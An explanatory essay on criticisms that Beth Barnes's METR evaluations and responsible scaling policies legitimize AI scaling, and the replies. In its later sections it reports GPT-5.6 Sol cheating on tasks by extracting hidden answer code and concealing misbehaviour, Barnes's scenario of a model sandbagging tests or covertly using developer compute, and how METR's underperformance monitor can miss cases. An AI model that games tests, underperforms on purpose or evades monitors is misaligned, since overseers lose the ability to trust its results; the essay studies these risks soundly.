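# Criticisms that Beth Barnes's evaluation strategy legitimizes AI scaling, and the replies

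## What is Barnes's strategy, and what do its critics object to?

Beth Barnes is an AI safety researcher and the founder of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what the most advanced AI systems can do. She and her colleagues helped devise responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. In an RSP, an AI company promises to put stated safeguards in place before its models reach stated levels of capability, and to hold back if it does not. Many AI developers have since adopted one. Some people who share Barnes's fears about AI think the approach has backfired. They say it makes scaling (building more capable models with more computing power, data and training) look safe when it is not.

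Barnes came to this work from alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Her staff profile, METR's *Beth Barnes*, lists research with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, and work at OpenAI on safety targets and on checking models for misalignment before release. At OpenAI she also ran experiments on debate, a method in which copies of a model argue over an answer so that a human judge only has to settle the narrow points in dispute. She then led ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. The team tested GPT-4 before its release, and in 2023 it left the center and became METR. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times profile that the Malaysian newspaper reprinted in April, describes Barnes as METR's chief executive, with a staff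 of about 30 and Chris Painter as president.

### How the strategy works

In a conference talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) described her team's two jobs as developing safety tests for cutting-edge models and developing standards that would make scaling or release depend on the results. She told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that the work on standards grew out of a question she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk took up in late 2022 about what would be roughly the best promise a company could sensibly make.

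A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators start with a scenario for how that harm might happen, identify what a model would have to do in it, and build tasks that approximate those activities and can be run and scored automatically. The tasks are less realistic than the scenario, partly because evaluators can't let a model commit actual crimes to test whether it can. METR has concentrated on whether models can act on their own and whether they can do AI research. A model that can gather resources or improve itself may be able to fill the gaps in its other abilities, and an earlier finding that it could not, say, design a weapon would then offer little reassurance.

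A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Barnes wants evaluators to look for the most capability that anyone could cheaply get out of a model, including a thief who removes its trained refusals and trains it further on dangerous material.

The next part is the threshold, the capability level at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. The company sets it in advance, names the safeguards, and commits to stop if they are not ready. Barnes told Filan that she most wanted to push companies on this commitment. Her impression of OpenAI's section on security was that the company said it would have good security, but she wanted it to say that it would not continue without it.

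Finally, someone outside the company checks its tests. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast, Barnes described two ways to do this without outsiders having to run every experiment. The company can write up its tests and defend them to an external reviewer, or an evaluator from another organisation can sit with the company's testing team and watch for fudging.

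Suppose a company worries that a thief might steal one of its models and let it copy itself from server to server. The company builds 20 tasks that such a model would need to manage, and it requires itself to have security that would stop a well-funded thief before any model passes 8 of them. Its staff guess that the danger begins at around 12, so the threshold of 8 leaves a margin. The company's best model passes 3. The company wants to train a successor with ten times the computing power, and past trends suggest that the successor would pass between 6 and 11 tasks, but the required security is six months away.

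Under the policy, the company may not train the big model without testing a smaller one first. It can wait, or it can use three times the computing power, stop, and test the result. If this smaller model passes 4 tasks, the company can plan another modest step. If it passes 7, the next step would probably cross the threshold, so the company waits until the security is in place. Meanwhile, an outside assessor tries to get higher scores from the model than the company's own staff did, and reports the results to the board.

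Companies have mostly tested models shortly before release, which Barnes told 80,000 Hours is "not necessarily the best time to check or intervene". By then, someone could already steal the model or misuse it inside the company, and the company has spent a lot of money on it and will strongly want to use it. She also suggested, as a "hot take", that testing before release could do harm if it delayed the release and the public learned too late what the company had built.

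The scheme does not penalize speed itself, so a company whose security team finishes early can train early. Barnes prefers requiring particular safeguards to requiring a slowdown, partly because people who disagree about when danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. She also worries that a pause in developing more capable models could come too soon. If nothing bad happened, people might lose patience with the idea, while computing power would keep accumulating. In her view, the most valuable time to go slowly is just before models become dangerous, when they could do much of the safety research themselves. She added that she did not think this picture was entirely right. Campaigners for a pause, which they usually want governments to impose, do not think anyone knows which safeguards would be enough.

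The version that companies adopted is looser than the one Barnes's team first considered, which was a common standard with specified safeguards at specified points. But companies differed too much. Google already had teams that guarded sensitive data on isolated machines, and OpenAI did not. Any rule that covered every company was either hopelessly complicated or far stricter than necessary. So the team settled for letting each company state its own red lines, with what Barnes called "general pressure and ratchet" to improve them over time. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had developed some of the ideas independently and published the first such policy. OpenAI and DeepMind followed, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul a larger group of companies agreed to write their own. In the invented example, the company picks the number 8 and can later change it.

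As of November 2026, METR describes its job as publishing research and assessments so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. It also speaks of the need for early warnings and for ways to verify what developers are doing. It describes its policy design work in the past tense, saying "Previously, we prototyped an approach" for tying safeguards to measured capabilities. The tense may not signal a large change, since by Barnes's estimate policy took up only about a tenth of METR's effort in 2024, and most of that was Painter's work. Still, giving warnings is a more modest role than running tests that decide whether training goes ahead, and the critics' case looks different depending on which role METR is trying to play.

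### What Barnes thinks of the companies

Barnes co-invented the policies, but when 80,000 Hours asked her how responsible the main AI companies were being, she said they were "extremely irresponsible" by the standard of what "a reasonable society that could actually coordinate would do". She considered them worse by her own standard, because she gives more weight than most people do to those not yet born.

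She immediately qualified this. She said the companies employ many good people who work hard within real constraints, and that some arguments for trading safety against speed make sense to her, such as the fear that an authoritarian state will misuse the technology. In her view, people's individual decisions are often reasonable. She thinks part of the problem is that companies don't coordinate, and part is that people handle small probabilities badly. Some of her colleagues at OpenAI, if she asked the right series of questions, would put the chance that their work led to everyone's death at 10 or 20 percent, but she said "it just wasn't really connecting."

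Barnes thinks things are about as likely as not to go broadly well. She counts as bad some outcomes that would not be catastrophic for people now alive, such as a gradual loss of most of the future's potential, but much of the risk she sees is of war, catastrophe and AI takeover.

When Barnes and her colleagues designed RSPs, they aimed to keep the total risk of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent, and the risk from any single release below about 0.1 percent because there would be many releases. She called this a bare minimum for a society making sensible decisions. By 2025 she no longer thought the world was on course to meet it, and she had begun to wonder whether elaborate proofs of safety were a distraction from basic precautions that might reduce the risk from 30 percent to 20. By her own account, the strategy has not so far delivered the level of safety it was designed for. That is a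 large concession, but it leaves open whether the world would be safer or more dangerous if nobody had tried the strategy.

Barnes thinks the record of people who joined AI companies to change their culture "looks pretty bad". Many gave up and left. She makes exceptions for people who are very good at institutional politics, who will put safety measures into the companies' products, or who are brave enough to blow the whistle. But she suspects that companies tend to screen out people whose principles are too strong.

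Her deeper reason is that, without outside evaluators, knowledge of what AI can do would collect inside the firms that profit from it, and she considers those firms poor judges of when to stop. She draws on the history of the Manhattan Project, which scientists joined to keep the Nazis from having the only atomic bomb. When that danger passed, nearly all of them stayed; Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception. An outside group with technical skill and no commercial stake can tell governments and the public what is coming. It can also test oversight methods that a company would never get around to trying, and hand them over ready to use.

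Her case for independence is strong for research and public warnings but weaker for oversight, because outsiders can inspect a company's unreleased models only if the company lets them.

### Three charges

Critics often call the result safety-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing. It means presenting work or promises as reducing danger when they mainly make continued AI scaling look acceptable. The term covers at least three complaints, and people who make one do not always make the others.

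One objection is that the policies license scaling. A company that promises to stop at 8 tasks also has permission to go on to 7, and if it chose the 8 itself, it may gain more from the permission than it gives up by making the promise. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has raised an objection of this kind. The objection is also political, because companies that regulate themselves give governments an excuse to delay regulating them.

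A different complaint concerns the measurements. A finding that a model falls short of a threshold may reassure people more than the test justifies, while a finding that models are improving fast may excite investors and spur companies to race. Some fear that METR's best-known graph has the second effect. It tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. The Star reports that AI companies have competed to outdo one another's scores on it. Pause campaigners tend to be very suspicious of evaluations. In *Low effort podcast #3*, for example, Elmore (2026) offered a recorded interview on the subject as context for her posts, which she called "scathing".

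The third charge is that METR depends too much on the companies to restrain any of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it is not independent enough, lacks the staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place evaluators such as METR inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Barnes more or less agrees with the critics about METR's work up to 2025, and told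 80,000 Hours that she would not describe any of it as "meaningful oversight".

The charges that METR has too much influence and too little are compatible, because a check that cannot stop companies may still reassure people, and would then be worse than no check. But one charge can also be true without the other. METR might have no power over companies and still do a great deal of good by telling the public what it finds, in which case the third charge would be true and the second false.

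None of the three charges requires that Barnes be insincere. "Washing" suggests someone with something to hide, and her remarks about the companies make that hard to believe of her. The charges allege effects, and if governments put off a law because RSPs existed, they did so whatever she intended. Likewise, a company might adopt a policy purely for show, and its staff or a regulator might later hold it to the text. Settling any of the charges would require knowing what companies, investors and governments would have done without the policies and the tests. Nobody observed that, so the evidence will mostly be indirect.

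Barnes told 80,000 Hours that companies tended to want METR to promise to test all of their models on request, "so that we can say we've run an eval on them". METR was not interested unless the procedure gave real assurance. Her answer shows that she understood how a company could use METR's name, but not that turning down such requests was enough to prevent it.

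## Do responsible scaling policies license companies to keep scaling?

In one sense, responsible scaling policies do license companies to keep scaling, by design. METR's September 2023 post introducing the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, gives the example of a model that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Such a model would probably also be very useful for medical research, so METR thought a developer could keep offering it if it could block harmful uses and stop terrorists from stealing the model. METR wanted policies that would reliably prevent dangerous situations without holding up safe development. The critics don't believe that anyone can yet tell safe development from dangerous development, or that a company would stop if it couldn't tell.

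### Campos's objections

Siméon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, published his critique in October 2023, a few weeks after METR's post. He had been studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and he thought METR had reinvented part of risk management and left out the rest. When a commenter suggested that the only problem was a lack of detail, Campos, who thought the principles were wrong, replied that he would keep the details and the tests.

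In ordinary risk management, an organization first decides how much risk is acceptable, stated as a likelihood and a severity. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. The organization then searches systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates how likely each one is, and reduces the risks until they fall below the limit. After that, it monitors the risks and reports to the people exposed to them.

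RSPs start with tests for particular abilities, without first setting a limit on the chance of mass death. One of METR's sample thresholds was a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why the line fell at "most", and whether it would be fine if only a tenth of them could do it. Nobody can answer that without a stated limit. He had the same complaint about Anthropic's statement that models at one of its levels were "unlikely" to survive on their own in the real world. That could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. He also found no procedure for discovering unforeseen dangers, such as two abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

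Some readers answered that nobody knows how to put numbers on these risks, and that wrong numbers are worse than vague words. Campos partly agreed. He expected early estimates to be overconfident, as he thought they had been in nuclear power, and he wanted analysts to work through scenarios as well. But he thought good forecasters would show their uncertainty in their estimates. He also expected an honest assessment of the most general models to come out as "stop". By his own reckoning, then, the framework he recommended would work much like a pause. Companies that reject a pause therefore have an obvious reason to resist the framework, but their resistance wouldn't justify skipping the assessment.

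He also complained that RSPs present too optimistic a picture. The phrase "responsible scaling" presupposes that scaling will continue. METR had published a graph showing a "safe region" without arguing that real models would stay in it. Anthropic promised safeguards appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophe while it was still working out how large the biological risks were.

Campos asked some forecasters and safety researchers about models at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which calls for stricter safeguards against theft and misuse. Several put the yearly chance that such a model would cause human extinction above 1 percent, and some put it as high as 5 percent. He wrote that if nobody could rule out a 1 percent chance, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling".

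This was an informal poll of people he didn't name, so it is weak evidence. Events haven't refuted it, because even at a risk of 5 percent a year, the world would have had a better than 90 percent chance of getting from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, to December 2026 unharmed. Paul Christiano largely conceded the objection to the name. He thought very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, but he considered it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not "responsible".

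The last group of objections was that some promises are weaker than they sound. METR's post allowed a developer, in some scenarios, to keep scaling past its own limits if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR didn't want careful companies to slow down while reckless ones took the lead. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and thought it nullified the commitment, because every AI company believes it is the good one. Campos also pointed out that Anthropic had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment", which would let it keep training as long as it released nothing.

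He suspected that supporters would defend weak policies by pointing to the strong ones that might replace them. He said that standards in aviation and nuclear power had improved, but over decades and after disasters. He asked for an example of a framework in any field that had improved within five years, and without large accidents, as much as RSPs needed to.

Campos proposed modest changes. Companies would rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Each would open by saying that one company had made these promises during a race, that nobody could show they were enough, and that governments should not adopt them as policy. It would then link to a description of sufficient measures for regulators to impose. An independent panel of risk managers, AI experts and forecasters would estimate how likely China, Russia, North Korea or Iran was to steal an ASL-3 model, and what might follow,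 and publish its methods and results. Campos thought five people could produce a solid first version of a better framework in six months.

### Did supporters hide a wish to stop?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI start-up Conjecture, made a harsher accusation in a post that same month. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believe a saner world would already have stopped the race to artificial general intelligence, and that continuing it brings a more than 10 percent chance that everyone dies. They argued that these people rarely say so in public but often speak in favor of RSPs. As a result, politicians conclude that the experts see an acceptable way to continue, and anyone who calls for a halt looks like an extremist. They noted that METR had described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They called this lying, accused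 Christiano of the "loudest silence", and wrote that his RSPs were helping to "safety-wash scaling". They added that anyone who held the belief could prove them wrong by writing it down publicly.

At almost the same time, Christiano wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared, but that the present risk was low enough for a company with a good plan for detecting and responding to danger to defensibly continue. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop and promote RSPs, wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. The charge of concealment fails against at least these two men. One commenter on the Leahy and Alfour post observed that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and honestly campaign for $15.

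The complaint about emphasis is harder to dismiss. Christiano and Karnofsky, two of the idea's leading supporters, said on a forum that in a better world they would have preferred to stop. An official who read METR's post but not the forum would not have learned this. Campos asked Karnofsky to put a statement like his forum one at the top of METR's post.

The accusation applies less to Barnes, because she has said openly that a pause could come too soon. She does not seem to have replied by name to Campos or to Leahy and Alfour.

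### First step or substitute?

Christiano did not offer RSPs as a replacement for regulation. He expected some companies to refuse them and others to adopt them without proper oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. But he believed RSPs would make good laws easier to pass, because regulators could copy practices that companies had already tried and the public would get used to the idea that AI needs serious precautions. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

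In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, presented RSPs as a workable way to pause. He welcomed the pressure from pause campaigners but said they had no coherent policy to put into law, whereas good RSPs were a concrete and necessary first step. In a comment on Campos's critique, he agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient. He thought they mainly disagreed about whether enacting them would make better rules easier to get later, and he expected AI's growing economic importance to keep creating chances to legislate. Campos thought policymakers tend to leave a rule alone once it looks good enough. His example was the European cookie banner, which he said nobody had fixed in seven years even though it annoys everyone.

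Karnofsky called RSPs "a robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company, where he now works. Campos answered that the compromise included only people less worried than Karnofsky, because more worried people had objected loudly. He joked that by that standard he could call global limits on computing power a robust compromise, with a footnote excluding everyone more optimistic than himself. This is a good objection to the word "compromise", but it doesn't address Christiano's argument that where people were actually discussing RSPs, the likely alternative was to do less.

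Governments have since adopted limited rules. Anthropic (2026) credits RSPs and similar policies with informing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, under which developers of the most advanced models publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but the laws are evidence against the idea that voluntary policies would prevent legislation altogether. Their content is closer to what Campos feared. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. Legislators mostly adopted the requirement to have and publish a plan, which is the least demanding part for companies.

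### How much risk is too much?

Barnes came to see RSPs as a step in the right direction in a world that would miss the limits behind them, 1 percent in total and about 0.1 percent for each release. The two limits fit together. If each of *n* releases independently carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten releases each carry a 0.1 percent risk of disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent. If each carries a 1 percent risk, the total is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. A single release at 1 percent uses up the whole allowance, even though that risk sounds tolerable for one model. The calculation assumes that releases are independent, which they are not, because one blind spot in the tests could affect all of them, but it shows why the limit for each release has to be so low.

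By this measure, Barnes and Campos hardly disagree about what would be acceptable. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that she would expect the world in general to reject "a whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilization for the sake of getting AI's benefits sooner. They differ on what to do when nobody meets the standard. Campos wanted the companies to admit it in their policies and governments to step in, while Barnes turned to basic precautions that might reduce the risk from 30 percent to 20.

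Those figures illustrate her reasoning, and nobody has measured either one. A cut of that size would leave the risk at twenty times her original ceiling. But it would also remove ten percentage points of risk, which is ten times the ceiling, so it would be strange to reject it for missing the ceiling. The critics' best reply is that the precautions may reassure governments enough to put off stronger action. If that delay adds ten points of risk, it cancels the reduction.

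### What became of the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which dropped the implied promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It is to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

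Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, explained that the old policy had assumed a model would at some point cross a recognizable line, and that the crossing would alarm people. In practice, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The next levels would have required protection against thieves backed by governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security in time without a pause, perhaps of years, or something that slowed the company just as much. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop alone, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid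 slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who similarly told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would trigger a halt. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable calls. Still, his account is the critics' best evidence, and it comes from a designer of the policy. A company that sets its own stopping point and judges whether it has reached that point has more reason to misjudge as it gets closer.

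Anthropic never used the white knight clause that had worried Campos. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke such a clause, but he expected that the announcement would alarm nobody and that other developers would learn from it that they could drop inconvenient commitments. He also said that the risk from current models was not high. Anthropic rewrote the policy instead, so it did not have to tell any government that its scaling was unsafe. Campos was right to doubt the commitment, but its weakness was Anthropic's ability to rewrite the policy, not the clause he had criticized.

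Karnofsky, speaking for himself, says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. But Hubinger, now his colleague, had called responsible scaling policies "pauses done right", and Barnes had told Filan that the commitment to stop was what she most wanted to press companies on. A legislator in 2023 could reasonably have believed that Anthropic had promised to stop. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but notes that it had always kept the right to revise its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the revision as a question of trust and asked how far the company had broken its promises.

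Karnofsky believes that without the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) from people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. That work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment helped to get it. He isn't certain it was worth all the effort. The new version gives Campos much of the disclaimer he requested, since it separates what a single company will do from what would make the industry safe, but it also drops the promise to stop.

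METR's reaction came from Chris Painter, in comments to Time that Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* relayed. He liked the emphasis on transparent risk reports and safety roadmaps that outsiders could check, but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. He took the change as a sign that Anthropic thought it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. METR's list of its 2026 updates includes no post on the revision. GovAI, an AI governance research group, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

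### A warning threshold, plausibly crossed

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

METR gave a more mixed verdict on Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger, and to that extent the threshold was in a sensible place. However, the public warning was late. METR published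 it on November 5, almost four months after July 15, and had already reported in September on its tests of another new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, went further the next day. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company will count the threshold as met if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause. Based on METR's companion assessment of Anthropic, she thought the company had already met the threshold. The assessment found that capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026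 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

Her conclusion assumes that the earlier year fairly represents the best rate of progress before AI helped much, and she had not seen the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication. Campos had complained that words like "unlikely" left too much room for argument, but informed people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had passed this threshold, which includes a number. However, that number measures the speed of progress rather than the probability of harm, which Campos had asked for.

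Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once an honest answer no longer obliged it to stop, and the statement to investors fits that prediction. If the company goes ahead with a model it considers high-risk, its policy now requires its Risk Report to explain the decision, compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

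## Do METR's measurements reassure people or speed up AI development?

METR's measurements could both reassure people and speed up AI development, because different people pay attention to different results. An official who learns that a model isn't dangerous may decide that no action is needed yet. An investor who sees how quickly models are improving may invest more. METR has published findings of both kinds, sometimes about the same model.

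### A low-risk finding and its conditions

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that METR had spent two weeks testing. METR considered two dangers: that AI might make AI researchers more than ten times faster, and that a model might acquire computing resources, keep them and operate without human control. It measured the model's abilities, projected how much OpenAI's models could improve in six months, and assessed whether the improved models could pose either danger.

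METR measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. To get a worst case for April 2026, it calculated many possible growth rates from past data, allowed for OpenAI having had an equally good model 60 days earlier, and took a figure near the top of the resulting range, 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that even 20 hours would be too little for either danger, so it judged the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over those six months to be very low, as long as progress stayed on trend.

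METR also relied on OpenAI's word that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, and knew of nothing that contradicted METR's results. "We have not independently verified these statements," METR wrote. METR did not test whether the model could help make biological weapons, and OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in biology and applying extra safeguards. Someone who heard only that METR had found the model low-risk could easily have assumed that the finding covered biological weapons.

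METR spelled out these limits and warned readers not to mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight". But companies and journalists can repeat a conclusion and leave out the limits. To show that this did harm, a critic would need to find an official who put off a decision because of a report like this one.

METR's next big test of an OpenAI model offers the critics more support. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it left out the cheating attempts.

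METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well have been right, but METR's own measurement had failed, and its reassurance now rested partly on evidence from OpenAI.

### When a good result means little

Barnes has described a worse problem than cheating. By early 2025 OpenAI was selling models that reasoned at length before answering, and it hid most of that reasoning. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that such a model might recognize one of METR's tests, work out that OpenAI would not want it to look dangerous, and deliberately do a mediocre job. She did not think this was likely, but she complained that the test result would be the same whether the model was weak or was capable and hiding it.

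Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why that is so damaging:

P(hiding | low score) / P(weak | low score) = [P(low score | hiding) / P(low score | weak)] × [P(hiding) / P(weak)]

If a model that hides its abilities is as likely to score low as a weak model, the first fraction on the right equals 1. The odds are then the same after the test as before it, so the testers have learned nothing about whether the model is hiding its abilities.

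With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to get around this by examining 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning. An automated monitor flagged seven as possible underperformance, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had earlier caught 79 percent of a set of artificial examples, so it would probably miss some real ones. METR expected that the model could easily tell it was being tested, and described its evidence against deliberate underperformance as weak.

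METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehavior. OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, which METR took as "a reassuring sign" that the company would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning makes sense, but it gives outsiders little idea of what a bad result would look like.

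METR added that no test done just before release could settle the matter, and that settling it requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Barnes had long thought that companies were testing at the wrong time. She told 80,000 Hours that a model nobody outside the company has seen could take over some of its developer's computing power and disguise how it was using that power. METR made the general case in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

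Late in 2025, METR (2025) announced plans to switch from assessing the risk from one model at a time to assessing the risk from each company as a whole. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends that assessors study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm. METR therefore largely accepts the critics' view of the single test before release.

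### How METR makes the graph

The worry about acceleration centers on METR's time-horizon graph. To make it, METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of computer tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, typically six times each. For each model, METR fits a curve of this kind:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

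Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model has a two-thirds chance of completing a one-hour task and a one-third chance of completing a four-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure horizons are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person two hours. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third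 of tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, a blog post called *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at about tenfold a year.

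Models then became too capable for the tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with Barnes as a co-author. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

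METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the times humans need for the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on the graph.

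Projecting the line forward is riskier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such projections with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found them 33 and 41 times too high for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI news publication, went further and said the graph shouldn't change anyone's views at all. That seems too strong, given how well the doubling time held up, but the graph shouldn't be used to predict when jobs will be automated.

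### Did the graph speed anything up?

In 2026 someone who had written one of METR's tasks published an essay regretting the work. In January the venture capital firm Sequoia had called the performance of AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on", citing METR's seven-month doubling. Venture capitalists tend to follow one another, so the essayist thought METR's graph had probably brought in more money for AI. The essayist also argued that companies and investors could profit from the information, while members of the public, who bear much of the risk, already knew roughly what AI could do from using it.

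The essayist also compared the graph to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, the chip-company founder it is named after, said in 2000 that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies feared falling behind and invested enough to keep up with the curve. On this view, the graph could spur AI companies on even if they don't train on METR's tasks. The Times profile of Barnes reported that the companies compete over their scores. The essayist was unsure of the overall effect, granted that governments might use the graph well, and praised most of METR's other work. The essayist favored measurements that imply what developers should do, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model.

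One commenter replied that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it could not have influenced the models already on it. The dates rule out the graph as the cause of the trend, and the faster pace also seems to have begun in 2024, before the graph was published. But Moore's point was about what keeps a trend going once people believe in it, so the dates don't refute it.

The commenter added that scaling laws, which relate a model's ability to the computing power and data used to train it, do not depend on anyone's will. That is true, but investors decide how much computing power to pay for. The essay lacks evidence of investment that would not have happened anyway. Sequoia's post shows that investors cite the graph, but they might cite it to support investments they already wanted to make.

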